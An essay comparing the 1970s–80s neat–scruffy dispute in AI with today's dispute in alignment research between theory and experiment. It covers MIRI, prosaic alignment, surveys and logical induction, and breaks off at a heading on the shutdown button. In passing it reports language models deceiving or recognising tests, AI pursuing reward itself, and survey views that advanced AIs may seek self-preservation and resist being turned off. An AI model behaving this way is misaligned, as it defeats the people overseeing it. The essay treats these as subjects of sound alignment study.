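# The neat–scruffy divide in AI as a precedent for theory-versus-experiment disputes in alignment

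## The old dispute in AI and the present one in alignment

In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) sorted one another into "neats" and "scruffies". A neat values proof and clarity, and derives systems from formal principles. A scruffy builds varied mechanisms, tests them and keeps what works. The words also apply to methods.

AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what their developers or users intend, has a similar division today. Some researchers want a mathematical understanding of reasoning and goals before anyone builds very capable systems. Others experiment on the kinds of systems companies already build. People in alignment sometimes mention the neats and scruffies as a precedent, usually in passing.

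The older dispute took place mostly within symbolic AI, which builds AI from explicit, human-readable representations and rules and dominated the field until about 1990. Poirier (2025), in *Neat Versus Scruffy*, notes that histories of symbolic AI often divide its researchers by pairs of opposites, such as neat versus scruffy or "logicist versus procedural". The participants were mainly people who wrote their programs' knowledge by hand, so the dispute was not primarily between logic and neural networks. They disagreed about what form that knowledge should take and what justifies trusting the result.

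### A neat proposal: the advice taker

John McCarthy, who had organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop regarded as the start of AI as a discipline, produced one of the earliest neat designs. *Programs with Common Sense* (McCarthy, 1960) proposed the advice taker, a program that would solve problems by reasoning from sentences in formal logic. Users would improve it by telling it things, and they would need to know almost nothing about how it worked inside. McCarthy's aim was a program with common sense, by which he meant one that deduces for itself a wide enough class of the immediate consequences of what it already knows and what people tell it.

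McCarthy chose sentences because he wanted machines that could eventually learn abstractions. Arthur Samuel's checkers program could already adjust the weights it gave to features of a position, but no existing or proposed scheme could discover a principle as abstract as "the opposition" in checkers. McCarthy thought this was because small, interesting changes in behaviour have no simple representation in a network of artificial neurons or in low-level machine instructions, whereas a sentence can state them directly. He therefore argued that a program able to learn something "must first be capable of being told it".

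The worked example is a man at his desk who wants to get to the airport. Some of the premises, lightly tidied, are:

```
at(I, desk)     at(desk, home)     at(car, home)
at(home, county)     at(airport, county)
at(x, y), at(y, z) → at(x, z)
want(at(I, airport))
```

The first two lines state where things are. The third makes "at" transitive, so if the desk is at home and home is in the county, the desk is in the county. The fourth states the goal. Another premise lets the man walk from where he is to any other place in the same walkable area, and a similar rule covers driving. Two more premises state that the home is walkable and the county is drivable.

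The desk and the car are both at home, so the man can walk from one to the other. By another rule, a man who walks to a place is then at that place, so he is now at the car and can drive to the airport by the driving rule. A general rule then joins the steps into a plan: if one action leads from situation A to B, and another from B to C, doing both in order leads from A to C. By the last premise, a plan that achieves something wanted yields a command to carry out its first step, which here is to walk to the car.

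McCarthy had not begun programming any of this, and he admitted that he had no complete account of how the machine would pick the relevant premises, sixteen in this case, out of everything in its memory. In the discussion printed with the paper, the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel said the paper belonged in a "Journal of Half-Baked Ideas" and objected to the transitivity rule for "at". If a man is "at" his desk, Bar-Hillel said, the word must mean something like "part of or right next to". Being right next to something is not transitive. If it were, a long enough row of neighbours would put everything right next to everything else.

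Bar-Hillel found this fault without a running program, by reading the premises, which anyone can inspect in a neat design. The fault was in how a symbol matched the world. A proof inside the system does not check that match, so the fault would remain even if the deduction from those premises were valid.

### A scruffy program: SAM

Roger Schank, who worked on getting computers to understand language, moved to Yale in 1974 to work with the social psychologist Robert Abelson. *Scripts, Plans and Knowledge* (Schank and Abelson, 1975) introduced the "script", a structure for knowledge about everyday situations. In the restaurant script, for example, the customer sits down, gets a menu, orders, eats, pays and leaves. Their group wrote this sequence by hand into a program called SAM, the Script Applier Mechanism, which used it to answer questions about short stories.

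In one story, John goes to a restaurant, the hostess seats him and hands him a menu, he orders lobster, is served quickly, gives a large tip and leaves. The story doesn't mention John eating. When asked what John ate, SAM still answered "Lobster", because the script fills in the steps that a storyteller leaves out.

In *What Makes SAM Run?* (1975), Wendy Lehnert, then a graduate student in the group, explained how the program chose among possible answers. When asked whether the waiter gave John a menu, SAM replied that no, the hostess did. It matched the question against the script and found that getting a menu is a fixed part of any restaurant visit, while the person who hands it over can vary. Lehnert had given it the rule that the variable part of a question is the interesting part, so SAM added the right person to its "No". For "why" questions, it used a fixed arrangement of goals, in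 which a customer gets a menu so they can order and pays so they can leave.

Lehnert compared this with what a logic-based program would have to do. It might reason that a customer usually gets a menu once, that one person hands it over, and that the host and the waiter are different people, and conclude "No". She doubted that anyone could build such a program, since nothing in particular would lead it to the first premise. Even if someone did, she added, it would answer only "No", with no sign of what the questioner wanted to know. Her objection is a strong one against deduction that has nothing to direct it. McCarthy had seen the same difficulty, and his design relied on choosing premises intelligently, though he had not worked out how to do that.

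SAM had the advantage of running, though that may not have proved much. The frankest account is Lehnert's own, in *Cognition, Computers, and Car Bombs* (1994). She recalls that the 1975 program knew one script and only the words in its two or three stories. The students fitted the stories to the program's limits and had not tried its question-answering rules on questions other than the ones they showed. Critics called it "ad hoc". A scruffy, as defined above, tests mechanisms and keeps what works, but SAM's testing was thin because its builders had picked the inputs. The group did have a theory, the script, and Lehnert says they built SAM mainly to illustrate it.

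### Abelson's contrast

Lehnert traces the labels "neat" and "scruffy" to Schank and Abelson, but Abelson credited an unnamed colleague, whom later writers identify as Schank. The labels spread through AI after Abelson used them in a 1981 keynote address to the Cognitive Science Society.

In *Constraint, Construal, and Cognitive Science*, the paper that went with the address, Abelson (1981) wrote that the neat wants things to be orderly and predictable, while the scruffy "seeks the rough-and-tumble of life as ...". He found the same opposition in art, politics, religion and child rearing. Within cognitive science, he wrote, each camp denied that the other belonged. Scruffies told neats that their work might look like science but had nothing to do with cognition, and neats told scruffies that theirs might look like cognition but had nothing to do with science.

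Abelson acknowledged that he was a party to the dispute. He preferred to start scruffy and become neater, because he could then judge what was important by the problem rather than by the available method. He cited a series of formal theories that had worked in a small area and failed outside it. For example, anthropologists had found that a few components, such as sex and generation, exactly described the kinship terms of many societies. They hoped to analyse whole languages and cultures in the same way, but found that little besides kinship terms and pronouns was so tidy. Abelson similarly remarked that an exact theory of how a bat strikes a ball will never explain what a run or an inning is.

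Abelson also conceded much to his own side's critics. He argued that scripts do have strict rules, since causes must precede effects and people do not step off an aeroplane into a swimming pool. But the Yale group had left most of these rules unwritten. A prankster could have given its program SAM a script in which the customer ate the check and handed the food to the cashier, and SAM would have had no rule for rejecting it. The neats' complaint was valid here, and Abelson proposed to answer it by writing the rules down.

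### The dispute in alignment

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that did much to establish the theoretical side of alignment. *MIRI's Approach*, a 2015 essay, explains how the institute chose its problems at the time. Its researchers asked which problems they still could not solve if the task were far simpler, for instance if they had unlimited computing power and a very simple goal. They then kept the problems that mathematicians could make progress on immediately, that ordinary AI research was unlikely to take up, and that nobody could safely leave to a machine.

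Filling the universe with as much diamond as possible is a far simpler goal than anything people would really want from an advanced AI. MIRI argued that no one knew how to write a program that would reliably pursue even this goal, even with a computer the size of Jupiter. The known brute-force methods search for actions that raise a score supplied from outside. A diamond-maker would instead have to find and count the carbon atoms in its own model of the world, and keep counting correctly when better physics replaced the idea of an atom.

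Work of this kind is called agent foundations. It is research on idealised mathematical models of reasoning, decision and goals, meant to make advanced agents understandable. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to pursue goals. MIRI later called much of this work "deconfusion", meaning the effort to make a vague concept precise enough to reason about.

A typical question is how an agent should reason about mathematical claims that it cannot yet prove, which researchers call the problem of logical uncertainty. Ordinary probability theory handles ignorance of facts, such as how a die will land, but not ignorance of logic, because its rules give probability 1 to everything that follows from the axioms and probability 0 to everything that contradicts them. For example, suppose a certain digit of pi is too far out for anyone to compute. Mathematics already settles whether that digit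 is a 7, so the rules require a probability of 0 or 1, but a sensible person would say about one in ten. An advanced AI would be in that position all the time, since it would have to guess the results of calculations it had no time to run, perhaps including calculations about its own future behaviour. Logical uncertainty concerns the remote consequences of what a program knows, whereas McCarthy's definition of common sense covers only the immediate ones.

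Prosaic alignment is research on aligning systems built with known machine-learning methods, without waiting for a new theory of intelligence. The researcher Paul Christiano named it in 2016 and argued for working on it. Researchers in this area now usually study language models, which are neural networks trained on large amounts of text and then trained further to follow instructions.

A typical question here is whether a given training change reduces deception in such a model. To answer it, a researcher first has to choose something to count, such as how often the model asserts a claim that it rejects when it has nothing to gain from asserting it. She then writes situations in which the model would gain from a false statement, preferably unlike any used in training. She runs them on two copies of the model, one with the training change and one without, and compares the rates. The result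 may well contradict her expectations, but its meaning can still be unclear. A lower rate may mean that the model deceives less, or that it has come to recognise the test. It is also unclear how far findings about present models hold for more capable ones.

Neither camp is purely theoretical or purely experimental. In its essay, MIRI calls extensive testing essential but not sufficient. The experimenter above has to do a little deconfusion before she can begin, because she must first say what she means by deception.

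### A short chronology, and four points of comparison

- 1958: McCarthy presents the advice taker at a symposium in Teddington, England.
- 1975: The Yale group presents SAM at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.
- 1981: Abelson's keynote gives the neats and scruffies a wider audience.
- 1983: Nils Nilsson, in his presidential address to AI's main American society, argues that the field needs both.
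- 2000: Eliezer Yudkowsky and others found the institute that takes the name MIRI in 2013.
- 2015: MIRI publishes its account of why it puts theory first.
- 2016: Christiano names prosaic alignment.
- 2018: MIRI describes its research as deconfusion.
- 2020: Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, whose AI textbook had earlier mentioned a "victory of the neats", write that deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, may be a resurgence of the scruffies.
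- 2024: MIRI announces that it will put policy and public communication ahead of technical research.

Whether the older dispute is any guide to the newer one depends on four points. One is which style produced the advances in AI, and whether it did so alone. This matters most to anyone who wants to cite a winner. A more basic point is whether intelligence has a compact theory at all or resembles the languages that defeated Abelson's anthropologists.

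The other two concern safety, which was hardly an issue for a program about restaurants. Scruffy work relies on feedback, meaning evidence from trials that shows an error in time to correct it, and a very capable AI might not leave that time. Neat work offers formal guarantees, which are mathematical proofs that, under stated assumptions, a model of a system meets a specification, or precise statement of what the system must or must not do. The usefulness of a guarantee depends on whether the model and the assumptions fit the world, and Bar-Hillel faulted the advice taker on this point.

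## Who has compared the two disputes, and how well the sides match

Explicit comparisons between the neat–scruffy dispute and the theory-versus-experiment dispute in alignment are rare. Most are internet forum comments, a few paragraphs long, by people arguing about something else. No published study seems to compare the two in detail. Some alignment researchers use similar words without discussing the history. Eliezer Yudkowsky called neural networks "scruffy" in 2008, and Jessica Taylor, formerly of MIRI, contrasted "messy" AI with "principled" AI.

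### Three forum exchanges

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built around neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. Yudkowsky had been sceptical of neural networks, and people on a forum about AI and reasoning asked whether MIRI should rethink its approach. One of them traced his scepticism to the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who favoured Bayesian methods, which represent beliefs as probabilities and revise them by a fixed rule. This person complained that MIRI treated anything inelegant as bad, and said AI researchers should use whatever works, including "scruffy" methods. Another participant found that view bizarre in anyone who cared about safety, because they thought it amounted to calling for a powerful AI that nobody could prove harmless.

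Someone else suggested that neural networks might be a legitimate way to build an AI even if mathematicians could prove little about them, though this could make safety research harder. The discussion then turned to the claim that any system simple enough to allow an interesting proof is too simple to be interesting. Someone replied with a counterexample, AIXI, a one-line mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would be extremely capable if a computer could calculate forever. No computer can, so the example is of little use for proving things about real machines.

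The person who defended scruffy methods also believed that neural networks could be elegant and derived from first principles. So they objected only to rejecting a method because it lacked elegance. Their opponent was asking for a proof of safety, which is different from elegance. An elegant training rule can easily produce a network with billions of parameters about which nobody can prove anything useful.

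A more developed comparison appears in a comment on a later essay, whose author accused most alignment researchers of studying what is easy to study and avoiding the hard problems. The commenter partly agreed, but likened the essay's position to that of many older researchers in language and computer vision. Those researchers had argued that neural networks learned only the surface patterns of language, with no meaning or model of the world, so making the networks bigger was no progress towards intelligence. The commenter thought they had described the networks largely fairly, but were wrong to conclude that nobody had made any progress. In the same way, experimental alignment work might help with the hard problems before it visibly addresses them.

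The essayist answered with a test of whether a piece of work would still be relevant after researchers had solved the rest of the problem by changing several things in unpredictable ways. He thought prosaic work failed it. The commenter replied that GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had been just as hard to judge at the time, because nobody knew whether a program that wrote stories about unicorns was a step towards general intelligence or an amusement.

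This is a good reply to a confident dismissal, but it doesn't show that the experimental work is succeeding. Researchers later answered the question about GPT-2 by building larger models, but there is no comparable evidence yet on whether present alignment methods will work on much more capable systems. The commenter also thought that at least nine in ten papers at the leading machine-learning conferences had contributed nothing to general AI, and the analogy gives no way to judge whether a given alignment project is like GPT-2 or like one of those papers.

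Around the end of 2025, a programmer who had worked near machine learning since the 1990s compared MIRI with Cyc. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down common sense by hand as a huge collection of logical statements. The programmer felt that MIRI's papers from the 2010s had the same "smell" because they seemed to treat alignment as a mathematical problem with a mathematical solution. In his view, Lenat and MIRI both assumed that people can make the inner workings of intelligence mostly legible.

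Someone objected that Yudkowsky had criticised Cyc and similar symbolic projects for years and had put his hopes in Bayesian probability, which might also be a mistake, but a different one. The programmer accepted most of this. He said that simple Bayesian programs had transformed spam filtering, and that people can still read them because each word in an email counts as a separate piece of evidence. But he added that such programs soon stop being readable in harder tasks such as recognising speech. The word "neats" came up only because another participant had asked several chatbots to name the programmer's "classic mistake", and one of them suggested it.

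The objection about Yudkowsky is sound, and it weakens any simple use of the precedent. The people in the neat role in these exchanges include Bayesians, researchers who wanted the true essence of language, and builders of symbolic systems, so the failure of one group's programme is only weak evidence against another's. For example, Lenat's team had to enter facts by hand, which a theorist studying logical uncertainty doesn't have to do.

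### Four distinctions behind the labels

Writers on AI were using the labels "neat" and "scruffy" inconsistently well before anyone applied them to alignment. Cozman observes in *No canal da Inteligência Artificial* (2021) that some writers call a researcher scruffy merely for being willing to deal with very complex systems. By that standard almost everyone in AI is scruffy, since nobody expects intelligence to be simple enough to avoid such systems.

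Correa da Silva (2025), in *Ethics through the Facets of Artificial Intelligence*, separates how the two groups implemented their theories from why they developed them. In his account, neats used logic and automated proof to build models that explain intelligence, while scruffies used layered networks that approximate a function step by step to build black boxes that reproduce its behaviour. He complains that people characterised the groups by technique when purpose mattered more, and points out that neither technique is tied to one purpose. A psychologist can use a neural network to explain how children learn verbs, and an engineer can use logic to schedule trains without trying to explain how people think.

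His own version of the labels also shows how far they have drifted. Schank and Abelson, the original scruffies, did not use neural networks.

Technique and purpose are still not enough to describe the cases that people compare. The labels bundle at least four distinctions:

- Formal or informal method. A formal method states its claims in logic or mathematics, with explicit rules for what follows from what.
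- Simple or messy subject matter. A researcher may expect a few principles to explain intelligence, or expect a large collection of separate mechanisms.
- Explanation or performance as the aim. Some researchers want to know why a system behaves as it does, and others want it to do a task well.
- Proof or testing as the warrant, meaning the reason for trusting the result.

A stereotypical neat works formally on a simple subject, wants an explanation and trusts proof. The table shows where five cases fall on the four distinctions, including interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained neural network.

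| Case | Method | Subject matter | Aim | Warrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McCarthy's logic | Formal | A few rules of reasoning applied to many facts | Both: sensible behaviour, for reasons people can read | Proof, from premises that people check by reading |
| Cyc | Formal | Messy: common sense as a vast stock of separate facts | Mainly performance | Testing on large problems |
| Deep learning | Mixed: mathematical models, with designs found largely by trial | Messy | Performance | Testing |
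| Agent foundations | Informal at first, formal in its results | Simple, at least for ideal agents | Explanation | Proof, plus informal argument that the result matters |
| Interpretability | Mostly informal experiments | A messy network that may contain understandable structure | Explanation | Testing |

Some of these entries are debatable, especially Cyc's, because Lenat used a neat's notation but his reason for trusting the result was closer to a scruffy's. Gonçalves and Cozman (2021), in *The Future of AI*, count Lenat among the neats because Cyc used an extended form of predicate logic, the same family of languages that McCarthy wanted for the advice taker. But they also quote a 1991 article in which Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum warned against "premature mathematization" and toy problems, and called for experiments on large problems.

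Deep learning is less purely scruffy than its reputation suggests. Nguyen points out in *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* that mathematics and code specify a neural network completely, unlike a material object, so theorists could in principle analyse it exactly. In practice, it has too many parameters, its functions are nested too deeply and its data are too noisy. Researchers mostly experiment and look for regularities, such as the tendency of performance to improve with more computing power. Nguyen distinguishes "epistemic rigor", which produces scientific understanding, from "operational rigor", which makes systems perform reliably, and finds that modern deep learning prioritises operational rigor.

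Interpretability shares the aim of agent foundations but gets its evidence the way deep learning does. Under the usual definition, it is prosaic alignment. Yet the author who accused most alignment researchers of avoiding the hard problems made an exception for interpretability. He denied that it was prosaic work and thought it might plausibly handle the core problems of alignment if it had about ten times as much time. Nate Soares of MIRI, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, similarly calls it a foundation stone for a future science of minds. These critics apparently care more about whether work explains something than about whether it is formal.

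Gonçalves and Cozman instead distinguish three attitudes among AI researchers, based on their goals. "Empirical scientists", such as Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon, build programs to understand natural intelligence. "System builders", among whom they put Yann LeCun and Peter Norvig, try to make systems as autonomous as possible, using whatever technique achieves that. The neats are "computer epistemologists", who study sound reasoning and try to reproduce the rational side of intelligence.

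Separating the scientists from the builders helps place some alignment researchers. Minsky thought the brain was a collection of improvised parts that worked on hundreds of principles or more, but he still wanted to explain it. Interpretability researchers are scruffies in the same sense, and theorists of logical uncertainty fit well among the epistemologists. Most other prosaic alignment has no obvious place in the scheme. Its researchers use the system builders' tools but don't share the goal of maximum autonomy, and many of them are trying to limit what an autonomous system will do. They want a system to follow someone's intentions, and nobody in the older dispute treated that as a problem in its own right.

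Much of the theoretical side of alignment also doesn't match the neats, because it isn't formal. *Alignment Research = Conceptual Alignment Research + Applied Alignment Research* (adamShimi, 2021) divides the field into conceptual work, which clarifies ideas such as deception and power-seeking and looks for possible solutions, and applied work, which tests those ideas and adapts existing machine learning to them. He says most of the field's big insights came from less formal thinking. He describes conceptual work as philosophical, but applied work as experimental and "sometimes formal". He sees mathematics as a tool for clarifying an intuition, and he worried that MIRI's example had led newcomers, himself included, to believe they needed a lot of it before they could contribute.

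Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute had never set out to turn all of philosophy into mathematics. Its researchers had tried to sketch how to align an advanced AI, immediately run into basic puzzles about self-reference and hypothetical choices, and wanted to resolve them quickly. In the same discussion he proposed sorting research on two scales, from prosaic to novel kinds of AI and from whiteboards to code. Since 2017, MIRI had pursued one of the less obvious combinations, novel AI and code, by running software experiments on new foundations for AI outside mainstream machine learning. Because that work was experimental but not prosaic, it does not fit well on a single scale from theory to experiment.

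### Whether alignment has two camps

In the best-known description of two camps, *More Is Different for AI*, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt (2022) distinguishes an "Engineering" approach to the risks of machine learning from a "Philosophy" approach. Engineers start from existing systems and look for problems that are already serious, or are minor but likely to get worse. Philosophers think about the limit of very advanced systems, and use thought experiments that would be implausible for any current system. Steinhardt reports that committed engineers tend to find Philosophy confused and ungrounded, while committed philosophers tend to think most Engineering work is irrelevant to long-term safety. These complaints are close to the ones Abelson's neats and scruffies made about each other.

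But the philosophers in this account are not neats, because they reason about imagined cases, usually without proving anything. They differ from the engineers most clearly in which systems they think about. Similarly, Steven Byrnes, another alignment researcher, suggested to adamShimi that "conceptual" might simply mean talking openly about superhuman AI, and "applied" might mean working on existing algorithms and hoping that the results will scale. Schank's group and its logic-minded critics disagreed about how to build a program that understands stories, and either side could examine what such a program did with a particular story. Nobody can yet examine the systems that Steinhardt's philosophers have in mind.

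One reader also disputed the name "Engineering". He argued that people in the field turn every safety problem into a machine-learning research problem, and that this is narrower than real engineering, which draws on many disciplines.

Steinhardt started mostly on the Engineering side, though with more sympathy for Philosophy than the typical machine-learning researcher, whose sympathy he put at about zero. After he published a companion essay, *Future ML Systems Will Be Qualitatively Different*, a reader asked for evidence that Philosophy had made better predictions. Steinhardt answered that each approach has strengths and limits. He thought machine-learning researchers would by default rely 95% on empirical evidence and 5% on philosophy when making predictions, and he recommended a split closer to half and half.

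His account rests on personal experience. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) draws on a survey of a larger group. (P(doom) is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About 66% of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their knowledge of eight technical terms, four of them from safety research, and their agreement with nine statements about AI.

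The answers formed two clusters. People who thought that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly" also tended to think that future AIs would be tools without goals of their own and that others overstate the risk of catastrophe. Field calls this view "AI as controllable tool". People in the opposing cluster, "AI as uncontrollable agent", tended to think that advanced AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves and that technical researchers should worry about catastrophe.

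Respondents familiar with safety research were more likely to hold the agent view. Of those who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways of supervising AIs more capable than their supervisors), 15% thought people could always turn an AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that unfamiliarity explains some of the scepticism, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to read about its risks.

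Field describes this divide as "related but distinct" from Steinhardt's. It is even further from the dispute between theory and experiment, because none of the nine statements concerns how researchers should study alignment. The clusters are correlations between answers, so they don't show that the respondents fall into two groups. The sample also included very few safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same Cambridge fellowship. Their average scores on the nine statements are all multiples of one-seventh, which suggests that only seven of them gave ratings.

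One figure, based on only seven answers, is weak evidence against the parallel with the neats. The safety researchers were more inclined than the academics to believe that existing machine-learning methods could produce an AI better at science than the best human scientists, with average agreement of 3.57 against 2.40 on a scale of 1 to 5. In the older dispute, people who distrusted a method usually doubted that it would get very far, as McCarthy did with artificial neural networks, whereas some people in alignment distrust deep learning because they expect it to work.

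Interviews give a better idea of how safety researchers themselves regard theory. *Big Picture AI Safety*, which the research organisation FAR AI published in 2024, reports on interviews with 17 people in the field, held between March 2023 and February 2024. When asked about the field's mistakes, nine said it had relied too much on theoretical arguments for expecting catastrophe, chiefly those of Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Only four extended the criticism to theoretical research.

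Alex Turner, one of the nine, gave the example of Bostrom's warning against aligning an AI by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Bostrom had argued that the AI would come to pursue the reward itself. Turner answered that some trained systems may do this, but nothing in the method guarantees it, so researchers have to examine the systems to find out. Turner was criticising informal arguments, whereas a scruffy of the 1970s might have accused the neats of being too formal.

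Evan Hubinger defended MIRI's older research in an interview, saying that when MIRI did most of it, there were no capable general-purpose models to experiment on and theory was the best anyone could do. By the time of the interview, he thought the best work was all empirical. If he is right, a researcher's style can depend on what there is to study and doesn't have to reflect temperament, as Abelson thought it did.

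The interviews can't show how common these opinions are. The interviewer chose people partly for the diversity of their views and counted only those who raised a point, so the eight who didn't raise it may have agreed with the nine who did. Nobody from MIRI was available to answer the criticism.

Some of the interviewees who favoured experiments still disagreed about what the experiments should deliver. Hubinger considered interpretability essential because he thought only looking inside a model could rule out deception. Changing the training might make deception less likely, but in his view nobody would know whether it had without looking inside. Ajeya Cotra wanted relatively more work on black-box evaluations, which test a model's behaviour from the outside. She thought these could provide up to 85% of what the field needs, while interpretability might provide all of it, but only after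 breakthroughs for which there was probably no time. Both trusted tests, but they disagreed about whether measuring a model's behaviour is enough or whether researchers must also explain it.

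## The case for theory first

### Minds without a theory of minds

In a 2023 essay on AI as a science, Nate Soares uses the field's history to argue for theory. He writes that early AI researchers tried and failed to work out how thinking works, and that the field later learned to build capable systems anyway by training very large neural networks on a great deal of data. He expects that the fastest route to more powerful AI will continue to reveal little about what happens inside it.

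On this reading, the success of scruffy methods is the source of the danger. Soares doubts that anyone can direct a smarter-than-human AI without understanding how it thinks, and scruffy methods may produce one before anyone has that understanding. Deep learning's record shows that people can build capable systems without a theory, but not that they can make those systems do what they intend. The scruffies' success there is therefore not enough to conclude that alignment researchers should experiment too. A weakness of the argument is that no advance in AI's abilities can count against it, so critics need other evidence, such as capable systems that people reliably control without a theory.

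One reader said the essay sounded like a complaint that aerodynamics had been a science until people started building planes. A defender replied that the Wright brothers understood flight far better than anyone understands a language model, and compared machine learning to ancient cooking and medicine, which had useful rules of thumb but few explanations.

Soares wanted researchers to understand AI better, though he did not claim that they understand nothing. He wanted them to be able to write by hand small programs that do what only trained networks can do now, and to predict a system's odd failures before anyone encounters them. Neither test requires a proof, and interpretability researchers could pass both by experiment, so the "theory" in his version of theory first is an explanation of how minds work, which need not be formal.

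A decade earlier, MIRI had argued with sceptics about how much of a system such a theory must cover. *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) is a transcript of the discussion, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy held with Eliezer Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser of MIRI. The main sceptics were Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei, later a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic. Yudkowsky had little hope of handing a finished AI project a set of results that would make it safe. He thought its designers would have to care about safety from the start.

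He wanted rigour where a system changes its own code or chooses its own policies, because a mistake there could permanently alter what the system is trying to do. He accepted looser methods elsewhere. If one part of a system only suggests proofs and another part checks them, he said, the first part can work in almost any way, provided it cannot break out and do harm. He was also content to use a vision module that had learned from data by a well-understood method. A safe overall design could include scruffy parts, but he thought it probably could not be added afterwards to a collection of parts that already worked.

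Steinhardt thought that the more technical safety research people do, the later in a system's development they can apply it. Building safety in from the beginning needs the least research, but someone then has to persuade far more developers to do it. Muehlhauser compared the task to writing software for an autopilot or a Mars probe, where engineers combine proofs, tests and spare hardware. Steinhardt answered that Mars probes benefit from a very restricted environment, since there isn't much in space to run into. The need to persuade developers is a real weakness in MIRI's position, because a theory that has to be applied from the beginning will do little for developers who don't start with safety in mind.

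### Solving a problem in principle

MIRI used the history of computer chess to defend its method of asking what would stay unsolved "even if the challenge were far simpler".

In an 1836 essay, Edgar Allan Poe correctly argued that the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine, was a hoax with a person inside. But part of his argument was that no machine could play chess, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the last and chess moves do not. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon described how a computer could play perfectly. It would list every possible continuation of the game to the end, mark the final positions as won, lost or drawn, and work backwards, counting a position as a win for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position that is lost for the opponent.

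No computer can finish this calculation, because there are too many continuations. By MIRI's count, Deep Blue, the program that beat the world champion, came forty-six years after Shannon's paper, and even it relied on approximations instead of searching the whole tree of moves. But MIRI argued that someone with only Poe's understanding would not have known what to approximate. Shannon's algorithm was valuable because it gave practical programmers concepts they could use, such as the tree of moves and the backwards search.

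MIRI's other examples are Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, who worked out a theory of computation before there were computers to run programs on, and Andrey Kolmogorov, who put probability on firm foundations after centuries of paradoxes. These are strong examples of useful theory, but MIRI picked them because they succeeded, so they can't show how often such efforts succeed. Chess was also an unusually favourable case, because its rules defined winning exactly and Shannon only had to find a way to win. Nobody has an equally exact statement of the goal in alignment. MIRI would agree, since its example of the diamond-making machine was meant to expose that gap, but the gap makes the forty-six years look like an optimistic guide for alignment.

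MIRI also used a case from engineering to argue that testing is not enough. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell had a computer evolve a design for an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One design turned the tracks on the circuit board into a radio, which picked up an oscillating signal from a nearby computer. MIRI pointed out that the experimenters would not have foreseen this if they had tested their designs only in a simulation that left out radio waves. That is a fair warning about simulations, but a theorist who left radio waves out of the model would have missed this too, and Bird and Layzell discovered it by using a real board.

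### Logical induction

The best-known product of this method concerns logical uncertainty, the problem of how to reason about things like a digit of pi that nobody has had time to compute. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) proposes a partial solution that treats probabilities as prices. Each mathematical sentence has a share that pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner who gives a sentence a probability of 30% must be willing to buy or sell its share at 30 cents. The reasoner publishes new prices every day.

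A "deductive process" slowly releases theorems. On day *n*, for example, it might release every theorem with a proof of at most *n* characters from the standard axioms of arithmetic. The reasoner must assign sensible probabilities to sentences before their proofs arrive.

A trader is a rule for placing orders that depend on the prices so far. It is efficiently computable if the time needed to work out its strategy for day *n* grows no faster than some fixed power of *n*. To value its holdings on a given day, one considers every way of calling sentences true or false that is consistent with the theorems released by then. The trader exploits the market if its possible losses never go below some fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. The criterion is then a single sentence:

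> A market is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trader exploits it.

For example, suppose the reasoner prices a sentence at 40 cents and its double negation ("it is not the case that it is not so") at 50 cents, although the two must have the same truth value. One of the paper's sample traders buys the cheaper share and sells the more expensive one in an amount equal to the price difference, so here it would trade a tenth of a share of each and make a cent with no risk. If gaps of that size kept appearing, the trader's profits would have no limit, so a logical inductor has to learn to close them.

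A similar argument applies to the digits of pi. Suppose the reasoner kept pricing the claim that the *n*th digit is a 7 at 30 cents as *n* grew. A trader could sell it these shares, keeping few bets open at once to limit its losses. The trader would have to pay out a dollar on about one share in ten, so it would make an average of 20 cents per share. To prevent this, the reasoner's price must approach 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits.

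Sentences about the market itself are harder. An example is "my price is below 50 cents". At 49 cents the sentence is true and everyone should buy, but at 50 it is false and everyone should sell. Garrabrant and colleagues avoided the paradox by requiring a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. A trader who buys at one price and sells at a higher one must then do neither at some price in between.

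They used the same fact to prove that logical inductors exist. For any trader, there are prices at which it makes no trades. They combined the traders into one "supertrader", adding more each day, and set prices at which it could not profit. *Markets are Universal for Logical Induction* describes the result as a prediction market that includes every possible polynomial-time trader, and calls the algorithm "extremely slow".

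Garrabrant and colleagues listed seventeen properties that earlier writers had wanted from a good reasoner. They designed their algorithm to have only two, being computable and being hard to exploit, then proved that ten more follow, at least in some formal version. For example, the reasoner's beliefs become consistent in the limit, and it learns to trust its future beliefs more than its present ones. This is a good sign that the criterion captures something real, because a definition made to fit one example rarely brings ten other properties with it. Aaronson wrote in *Stuff That's Happened* that the paper directly addressed a question his blog readers had repeatedly asked him.

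But the paper describes the algorithm as "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and has no way to decide which questions are worth thinking about. Most of its good properties hold only eventually, with no useful bound on how long that takes. This makes the comparison with chess less encouraging, because a chess program that searches only ten moves ahead still plays decent chess, while a guarantee that holds only in the limit ensures nothing on any particular day. Engineers would need a version that uses less computing power and keeps some of the guarantees at finite times, and the 2016 paper did not supply one.

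### The shutdown button

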